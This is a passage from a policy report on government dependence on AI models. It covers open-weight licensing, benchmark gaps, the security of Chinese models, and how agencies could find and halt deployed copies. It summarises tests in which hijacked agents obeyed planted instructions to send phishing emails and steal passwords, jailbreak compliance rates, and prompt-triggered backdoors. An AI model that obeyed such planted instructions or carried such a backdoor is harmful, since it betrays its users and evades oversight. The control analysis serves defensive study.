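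Open weights also make it easier to change contractors. In the earlier example of an assistant for helicopter mechanics, the Army could give its adapter to a rival contractor, but not the base model. If the base model were open, the rival could download it. Some firms already sell work based on open-weight models. Deloitte, for example, opened a practice in September 2026 that builds applications on them, according to *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026).

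A government that uses open-weight models still depends on developers to train new ones. If one developer stops publishing its weights, the government can switch to another company's open model without either company's permission.

### Announcements and actual use

When Meta exempted US national security work from its ban on military uses in November 2024, it named 14 companies that would bring its Llama models to the government. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Clegg (2024) wrote that Oracle was building a tool to combine aircraft maintenance documents and that Scale AI was tuning Llama to help plan operations and find adversaries' weaknesses. Lockheed Martin (2024) reported that its own engineers had already built Llama into LMText Navigator, a tool that processes large amounts of data on the company's premises. This tool was already in use, but by a contractor rather than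 a government agency.

OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025. The larger one has 117 billion parameters and runs on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, Axios' *OpenAI's new models reshape the race with China* (2025) reported. By November, the US military and its contractors had shown strong interest in the models, according to CSET's *OpenAI's Open-Weight Models Are Coming to the US Military* (2025). EdgeRunner AI built its military model on the smaller model.

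The Pentagon included two suppliers of open-weight models, Nvidia and Reflection, in its May 2026 group. Nvidia was to supply its Nemotron models and Reflection other open-weight systems, according to Choo (2026). Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reported that Emil Michael called open source "a new effort here at the department" and said the Pentagon wanted "diversity of supply" after its experience with one partner, evidently Anthropic.

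Reflection unveiled its first model, Beam, on October 5, five months after the Pentagon's announcement (Forlini, 2026, *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*). The weights followed on October 16. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* promised to prevent "AI vendor lock" but gave no dates for putting any model into use. In July, Senator Warren's office accused the Pentagon of releasing "no meaningful information about contractual guardrails" (*Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, 2026). There appears to be no public confirmation that Nemotron or Beam is running on a classified network.

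### What a license can enforce

Open-weight licenses vary considerably. OpenAI released its two models under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source license that does not restrict what people use the software for.

Amazon released its Ergo model on December 1, 2026, under its own license. Users may run, modify, tune and redistribute it for free, subject to an acceptable use policy, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). A company that offers Ergo as a service needs a separate agreement with Amazon if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million in any 12 months. Large defense contractors take in far more than that, so an agency that wanted one of them to host Ergo as a service could still need Amazon's consent. Cornelißen (2026), in *Amazon Ergo*, points out that Ergo's license is not open source.

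Meta's terms are stricter. Mobile World Live reported that Llama's rules bar military, warfare, nuclear and espionage uses, apart from the American exemption. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* also denies companies based in the European Union rights to any multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. A German drone maker could not build its own product on such a model, though it could use somebody else's product that contained one.

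Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* lets the company terminate the license of a user who breaks any of its terms. The user must then "delete and cease use of" the model. This gives a government more security than a subscription does, because Meta must cite a breach to end the license.

The clause's force depends on who holds the copy. A contractor with other customers and assets to lose will probably obey it. Its lawyers may not let engineers start work without permission, which helps explain why Meta's exemption mattered. But if an agency kept its copy on a classified network, Meta would probably never learn of a breach. Even if it did, US law generally lets a copyright owner sue the federal government only for money, so a court would be unlikely to order the agency to delete the model. Whether copyright protects weights at all is also unsettled. Meta has no practical way to enforce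 the clause against a hostile army.

### How far open models trail closed ones

With Ergo's release, Amazon (2026) published scores for eight open-weight and five closed models on 12 tests. The table gives six of them. Higher scores are better. Kimi comes from Moonshot AI and GLM from Z.ai, both Chinese companies. The French developer Mistral supplies France's armed forces.

| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | GLM 5.3 | Mistral Large 4 | Beam | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Best closed model |
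|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (coding) | 74.2 | 77.9 | 69.5 | 59.1 | 42.0 | 3.7 | 75.2 (Fable 5.2) |
| AI SWE (Amazon's private coding test) | 65.4 | 58.6 | 44.3 | 39.4 | 26.4 | 4.1 | 85.3 (Opus 5.5) |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks) | 46.2 | 63.3 | 36.9 | 30.1 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 65.2 (Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5) |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 21.3 | 35.7 | 5.7 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 70.2 (Fable 5.2) |
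| Ultra Long Horizon (Amazon's private test) | 20.5 | 13.1 | 9.7 | 7.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 72.6 (Fable 5.2) |
| GDPval-AA 1.0 (professional work) | 86.2 | 89.0 | 87.4 | 86.7 | 81.9 | 78.7 | 90.8 (Opus 5.5) |

The gap between open and closed models depends heavily on the task. Kimi beat every closed model on DeepSWE, and on professional work even the weaker open models came fairly close. On very long tasks, the best closed model scored more than three times as high as Ergo. A ministry could reasonably use an open model to draft reports or write routine software, but it would lose a lot of capability by using one as an agent that works alone on a long project.

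Amazon ran most of these tests itself. Ergo ranked first among open models on all three of Amazon's private tests but on only one of the nine public ones. Amazon argues that private tests are fairer because no developer can train on the questions, but outsiders cannot check the tests. According to Cornelißen, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 and Ergo 38 in an independent index from the research firm Artificial Analysis.

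The models from the Pentagon's two open-weight suppliers did worst. Nemotron scored close to zero on every coding test but respectably on professional work, so it may struggle with long chains of actions, or Amazon's test setup may have lowered its scores. Beam performed as well as an older GLM model in Reflection's own tests, according to Forlini. Amazon Web Services also belongs to the May group and now has a much stronger open model, Ergo, though it is unclear whether its agreement covers that model.

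The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's testing body for AI, evaluated the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the leading American models (CAISI, 2026). On the tests that DeepSeek had chosen to publish, the model seemed only two months behind.

CAISI combined its results into a single score for each model, on a scale where 200 points triple the odds of solving a task:

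odds ratio = 3^(difference in score ÷ 200)

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek scored 800. With a 460-point lead, GPT-5.5 had about 12.5 times the odds of solving a given task, so it would solve a task about 93 percent of the time if DeepSeek would solve it half the time. CAISI belongs to a department that promotes American AI, but it chose its tests before seeing the results.

Eight months may make little difference to some agencies. An agency that took seven months to approve each model would have started using GPT-5.5 only in late November 2026. By then it could have downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro. In Amazon's comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo each beat both of the older closed models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, on 11 of the 12 tests. But open models also need security approval, so a slow agency would get Kimi K3.1 Pro late too.

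Cyber operations are a clearer exception. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, an earlier Kimi model, K3, reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5, according to Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In a separate test with 41 known software flaws, K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, while the strongest models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. The testers switched off the American models' external safeguards, so the public versions would probably have done worse.

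### The trouble with Chinese models

According to *Reflection AI unveils an open-source Western answer to Chinese labs* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026), Reflection is pitching Beam to the many Western governments that won't or can't use Chinese models. Until Ergo appeared, avoiding Chinese models meant using a much weaker open model.

In September 2025, CAISI reported that official tests had found weaknesses in three DeepSeek models. It tested for agent hijacking by slipping malicious instructions to agents carrying out tasks. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents based on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords. When testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8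 percent for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

Hijacking could be dangerous even on an air-gapped network, because an enemy could plant instructions in a document that an analyst later gives to the model. The political bias would matter most to an intelligence agency that asked the model about Taiwan. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, which may suit a military that dislikes refusals, but anyone else who downloads the model gets the same help.

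None of these results proves that a Chinese developer hid a backdoor in a model, since weak safeguards can also come from haste or different priorities. But tests could miss a backdoor, just as they could miss a hidden fault in Claude. Reflection argues that open models are safer because more researchers can inspect them. That is true of common faults, which thousands of users will run into, but less so of a fault that appears only when a prompt names a particular warship, because most users will never write such a prompt.

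Governments have mostly restricted Chinese AI without waiting for such proof. In early 2025, the US Navy told its personnel not to use DeepSeek, and Australia banned DeepSeek's products from government devices, citing the data they collect and Beijing's power over the company. The data concern applies more to DeepSeek's app than to a downloaded copy of the model, which need not send anything to China. The first draft of the General Services Administration's AI clause would also have banned foreign AI. By December, the United States was considering restrictions on Chinese AI companies, The Rundown AI reported, citing *Wired*.

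A domestic closed model carries less risk of foreign sabotage than a Chinese open model, but it leaves the buyer dependent on a supplier for access or updates. Ergo is a reasonable alternative for American agencies because it is an open-weight model from a domestic company and nearly matches Kimi on several tests. A European ministry that distrusts both Beijing and Washington has a harder choice. Ergo's weights would keep working if relations with Washington broke down, but an American company would still train the next version. Mistral Large 4 avoids dependence on an American company, but it scored below Kimi on all 12 tests.

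### The work that comes with the weights

Millward reported that Amazon makes customers who download or tune Ergo responsible for evaluating and safeguarding it. A government that runs the model itself therefore takes on work that a developer would otherwise do.

The government has to install security patches for the software that runs the model. If someone finds a way around the model's safeguards, the government has to retrain the model, add its own filter or wait for the developer's next release.

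Every round of tuning also creates a new model to test. If six military commands each tuned their own version and the base model changed twice a year, they would have 12 models to test each year. Reflection published tools that measure how tuning changes Beam's abilities and safeguards, according to *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes* (Deutscher, 2026). These tools save time, but a military would still need its own tests, for example of how the model handles the rules of engagement.

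The strongest open models also need large servers. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, so its weights take up at least 550 gigabytes at 4 bits each, about half the memory of an eight-processor Nvidia H200 server. Amazon optimized Ergo for its own chips, and TechCrunch thought it unclear how easily customers could run it elsewhere (quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'*, 2026). Hosting Ergo privately also costs more than renting it, according to *Amazon’s Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house* (Gupta, 2026).

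The government also needs engineers with security clearances who can maintain and retrain the model. It can hire a contractor, but if its own staff cannot judge the contractor's work, it will depend on the contractor instead of the model's developer. That dependence is easier to end, because a competing contractor can take over the same weights.

A government that uses an open-weight model can alter the model's trained refusals, so it decides which of the developer's limits to keep. It also has to detect misuse by its own staff.

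The developer has no technical means of stopping the model. If Amazon discovered a dangerous fault in Ergo in January 2027, it could publish a warning and take the files off its download page, but copies on a navy's ships would keep running. Amazon might not know which navies to warn. Only the navy could find its copies and shut them down, and that would not affect the copies its enemies had downloaded.

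## Stopping a model when only the government can

On June 5, 2026, in a memorandum known as NSPM-11, President Trump ordered US national security agencies to make sure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system their staff depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. According to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*, this means a developer cannot withdraw a deployed model by itself, even over a safety concern. The wording leaves open whether a developer may keep an off switch that it can use only with the government's consent. If the words about approval apply only to modifying a system, even that switch would be prohibited.

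The memorandum gives agencies less guidance on how to stop a model themselves. It requires AI systems to be "controllable", which the White House defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". It also defines "AI incident response", which includes detecting failures and recovering from them, but no order in the public text uses the term. A classified annex may go further.

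### Existing duties

The most specific US rules on stopping an autonomous system apply to weapons. The current public text of the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires a weapon to complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended or, if it cannot, to break off or consult its operator before continuing. Trained operators must have clear procedures for switching the weapon's functions on and off. Weapons that use AI must also follow the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles, one of which calls for the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

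These duties suit a drone with an operator at the controls, but they do not clearly cover a language model that sorts intelligence reports, even if its summary leads to an attack. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. The Pentagon would then need a way to disengage the model that proposes targets as well as the missile that hits them.

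NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon until September 3 to update the directive. Three months later, no update appears to be public, so the 2023 text probably still applies. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists a measure requiring the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days of waiving the directive. Lawmakers would learn of the waiver from this notice, but not whether anyone could still stop the weapon.

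Civilian agencies have a broader duty. A 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-21, requires them to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI, such as systems that affect people's safety or benefits, and to stop using any that do not comply. An agency's chief AI officer may waive a safeguard that would obstruct critical operations. The rules exempt national security systems. NSPM-11 ordered a similar policy for those systems, also by September 3, but did not require its publication.

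Congress had not settled the matter by early December 2026, when the fiscal 2027 defense bills were not yet law. Field found provisions on supply chain risk in the bills, but these mainly affect which suppliers the Pentagon may use. The Senate bill also restricts some officials' travel until they meet set objectives. Lawmakers could use the same penalty to enforce a requirement to count deployed models or rehearse a shutdown.

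An older power covers almost any software on an agency's network. The official who granted a system its authority to operate can withdraw that authority. Further use is then unauthorized, but someone still has to find the copies of the model and shut them down.

### The removal of Claude

The government's February 2026 order to stop using Claude tested whether agencies could do so. Many civilian agencies reached Claude through accounts or shared services, which they could block quickly. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access on March 3, and Claude was gone from the Treasury's systems by the end of that week, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The Department of Health and Human Services told employees on March 2 to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". The department would have done better to start this work before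 it was ordered to stop using Claude.

Removing Anthropic's products was harder for the Pentagon. In an early March memorandum, its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave its components 180 days to remove them from all their systems. These included systems for nuclear weapons, missile defense and cyber warfare, CBS News reported. Contractors had to stop using the products in defense work by the same deadline. Only Davies could grant exemptions, and only in "rare and extraordinary circumstances", according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). Each exemption required a plan to reduce the risk.

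Hegseth's original six-month deadline was August 27, and Davies's memorandum moved it to September 2. On April 2 she issued a nearly identical memorandum that restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to September 29, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). The new version, issued a week after a court suspended one of the two designations, no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk".

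The order also moved slowly down the chain of command. The Air Force took seven weeks to issue its own instructions, which were less than a page long. The Air Force Research Laboratory took another seven weeks to send contractors a formal notice, though some had heard earlier. The notice went out on July 9, after 98 of the 180 days had passed.

The laboratory asked contractors to search their systems for Anthropic's products, report what they found through a web form by August 1, and remove it by September 1. Breaking Defense pointed out that a company may not know that an application relies on Claude, because software firms often build on one another's products. The Pentagon was asking for information that some contractors did not have, and it evidently had no complete list of its own.

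Claude was hard to remove even where everyone knew it was in use. Maven, the Palantir platform that supports intelligence analysis and targeting, used prompts and workflows built with Claude, according to Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026). A prompt written for one model may work badly with another. Scientific American reported that staff had to take out each integration separately and that any replacement needed security approval. Each model also makes its own kinds of mistakes, so analysts who had learned to spot Claude's had to learn the replacement's.

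On September 10, Emil Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the work on classified systems had moved to other models, and that Maven had moved "months ago". By October 5, 220 days after Trump's order, the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

It is not publicly known whether Davies granted any exemptions or whether anyone checked the contractors' reports. Claude also remained available outside the ban. One US official told Vincent that they paid for it at home, where they could do in 20 minutes what would have taken four hours on government systems.

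The search for copies of Claude is a better guide than the 220 days to how fast the Pentagon could stop a model in an emergency. Neither the court nor the lack of a replacement kept the Pentagon from searching, yet contractors were still looking five months after the order.

### One fault in four deployments

Suppose a university engineer discovers that a widely used model sometimes mixes up map coordinates when a prompt contains two different formats, and returns a location several kilometers off. A disaster relief agency uses the model on the developer's servers, an intelligence agency runs it in an air-gapped cloud, and an army has installed it on 1,000 vehicles and drones. The developer has also published the weights. The engineer reports the fault to the developer.

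| Question | Developer's servers | Air-gapped cloud | Field devices | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns of the fault? | The developer, at once | The agency, if the developer warns it | Army headquarters, then each unit | Anyone who reads a public warning |
| Who can order a halt? | The developer, or the agency for its own staff | The authorizing official or the head of the agency | The commander | Each owner, for its own copies |
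| How does the order travel? | As a command to the servers | By hand or through a guarded link, then to the operators | By military radio, or at the next maintenance visit | As a public notice that owners may ignore |
| How does anyone confirm it? | Test requests fail | Logs show no use and a search finds no active copies | Each unit reports back | Each owner can check only its own copies |

The developer could stop the model within minutes on its own servers. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that a central system can stop the model output of an internal job within 35 seconds of a halt order, not counting the time someone takes to decide. OpenAI can do this because it runs those jobs itself and knows where they are. The system does not reach copies held by customers, such as o3 at Los Alamos.

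The intelligence agency might lose a day before anyone gives an order. The developer's warning would probably arrive on an unclassified network, and someone would have to transfer it to the classified network with a few prompts that reproduce the fault. Staff might then decide that it is enough to filter out requests containing coordinates, which would keep the model available for translation and summaries.

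If the agency wanted to stop the model completely, it could search its storage for files with the same checksum as the weights. This would find exact copies, even renamed ones. But fine-tuning the model or reducing its weights to 4-bit precision changes the checksum, so the search would miss those versions unless the agency had recorded which models it made from the original.

On the field devices, every step loses some copies:

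share stopped = share found × share reached × share shut down

If the army knows the location of 95 percent of its copies, can reach 90 percent of those on the first day, and shuts down 98 percent of the ones it reaches, it stops 838 of the 1,000. The other 162 keep running. If only 90 percent of the units that stopped a copy report back, headquarters can confirm 754 shutdowns. The units the army can't reach may also be the ones in the most danger, because a unit under enemy jamming is hard to contact and probably in a fight.

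With open weights, only a public notice could reach every owner, but an enemy could also learn from it how to trigger the fault, then plant documents with mixed coordinates for an army's analysts to find. Keeping quiet would leave every other owner exposed. The developer could warn the governments it knows first and publish a few days later, as software companies often do with security flaws, but users it does not know would have to wait.

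### Substitutes for the developer's switch

A register of copies would address the failure that the Claude removal exposed. It would record each copy's location, its version, the model it came from and the person able to shut it down. Contractors would have to update it whenever they put a model inside a product. The Air Force laboratory started a crude register, in the form of a web form, after the order to stop. A permanent register would be valuable to foreign spies because it would show where the armed forces depend on AI, so each command might have to keep its own part.

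Customer-held keys, such as the short leases described earlier, would eventually stop copies that are missing from the register. Google's connected servers show that a product can shut a model down after losing contact, but Google controls the shutdown. There appears to be no public trial of a military system in which the customer issues the leases.

If suppliers had to report faults, the government would have a reason to act in time. The General Services Administration's June draft clause required suppliers to report changes that materially weaken a model's safeguards or performance. That requirement would not clearly cover the coordinate fault, because the model has not changed. A better clause would cover newly discovered faults, set a deadline of perhaps 24 hours for dangerous ones, and require the developer to supply prompts that reproduce them.

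The response to the SolarWinds hack is evidence that such a warning can quickly halt the use of ordinary software. On December 13, 2020, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ordered civilian agencies to disconnect or power down SolarWinds network-management products that contained malicious code inserted by hackers. Emergency Directive 21-01 required agencies to report by noon the next day. But the agencies were looking for a product with a known name on their own networks, which is easier than looking for a model inside somebody else's application.

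The developer and the government could share the power to halt a model. If both had to agree, either could keep a dangerous model running. If either could act alone, the developer would regain the power NSPM-11 tries to remove. A compromise would let the developer demand a halt and require the government either to comply or to record its reasons for refusing and send a copy to an inspector general. The developer could not disable anything, so this should satisfy even the strict reading of the memorandum. No government appears to have tested such an arrangement for a military model.

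The Pentagon has gone furthest with fallback models. Michael called it a mistake to have relied on a single model, whatever the merits of the dispute with Anthropic. By his account, Maven's users prefer the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and find Grok much faster than either. Michael had an interest in presenting the change as a success, but Maven did keep working with other models. But that switch was planned and took place over months. In an emergency, a fallback helps only if it is already installed and approved and staff have practiced with it. It should also be built on a different base model, because two versions tuned from the same weights may share a fault.

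Regular drills would show whether any of this works. Once a quarter, a command could shut down one model without warning most of its staff, then measure how long the shutdown took, how many copies kept running and which tasks failed. The first drills could use training networks, where a mistake would do little harm. NSPM-11 calls for an AI test range and for joint exercises with companies on attacks against AI systems, and either could include a shutdown drill. There is no public record of the Pentagon running such a drill.

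### Whether the user will give the order

All these measures leave the decision with the organization that relies on the model, which may be the least willing to stop it. A commander who halts a model loses a useful tool, and that loss is immediate and visible. The harm from leaving it on is uncertain, may fall on somebody else and may be hard to trace to the model.

The Claude dispute gives this objection some support. Before the designation, an official told Axios that any break would need "an orderly replacement" (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). After Trump's order, the armed forces kept using Claude in the campaign against Iran while they waited for a replacement, according to *Washington Post* sources cited by McNamee. Davies warned of "potential catastrophic risks to the warfighter" in a March memorandum but still allowed 180 days.

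The Pentagon may not have believed that the deployed copies were dangerous, and the California court found little sign that it did. If it didn't believe this, its delay does not show that it would tolerate a fault it took seriously. But an organization that depends on a model has a motive to doubt reports of a fault.

Internal oversight is limited. The Pentagon assigned an office to oversee responsible use of AI in 2022, but the Government Accountability Office found that the office had filled only three of its ten positions by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). Under NSPM-11, agency heads may also grant themselves exceptions of up to a year to keep working with a company the memorandum would otherwise exclude, though they must report each exception to the White House within 30 days.

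The reply is that only the user knows what harm a halt would do. Michael told a podcast he was alarmed that Claude might fail or refuse during a raid like the one in Venezuela. Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying "we left our people at risk". A developer does not know, and may not be allowed to know, that a rescue is under way or that a unit has no other way to read intercepted messages. Stopping the model then could kill people whom the fault would never have harmed.

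This is a good reason not to let a developer halt a model in the middle of an operation. It does not show that the user should decide alone, because the cost of stopping is only part of the calculation. A halt is worthwhile if

chance that the fault appears × harm if it does > cost of stopping

The developer can estimate how often the model makes the error, and the commander knows how staff use the answers and what they would lose without them. If the coordinate fault affects one answer in 1,000 and a headquarters asks for 500 locations a day, it will get a wrong location about every two days. That may be tolerable if an analyst checks every location against a map, but not if the locations go straight to artillery.

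Stopping a model also does less harm once an operation ends or a fallback is ready. A commander could therefore be allowed to postpone a halt for a day, with any longer delay requiring approval from an official whose own work does not depend on the model. Davies's memorandum was similar in that the commanders who used Claude could not exempt themselves. But their first deadline was six months away, so they did not need an exemption to keep using it during the fighting in Iran.
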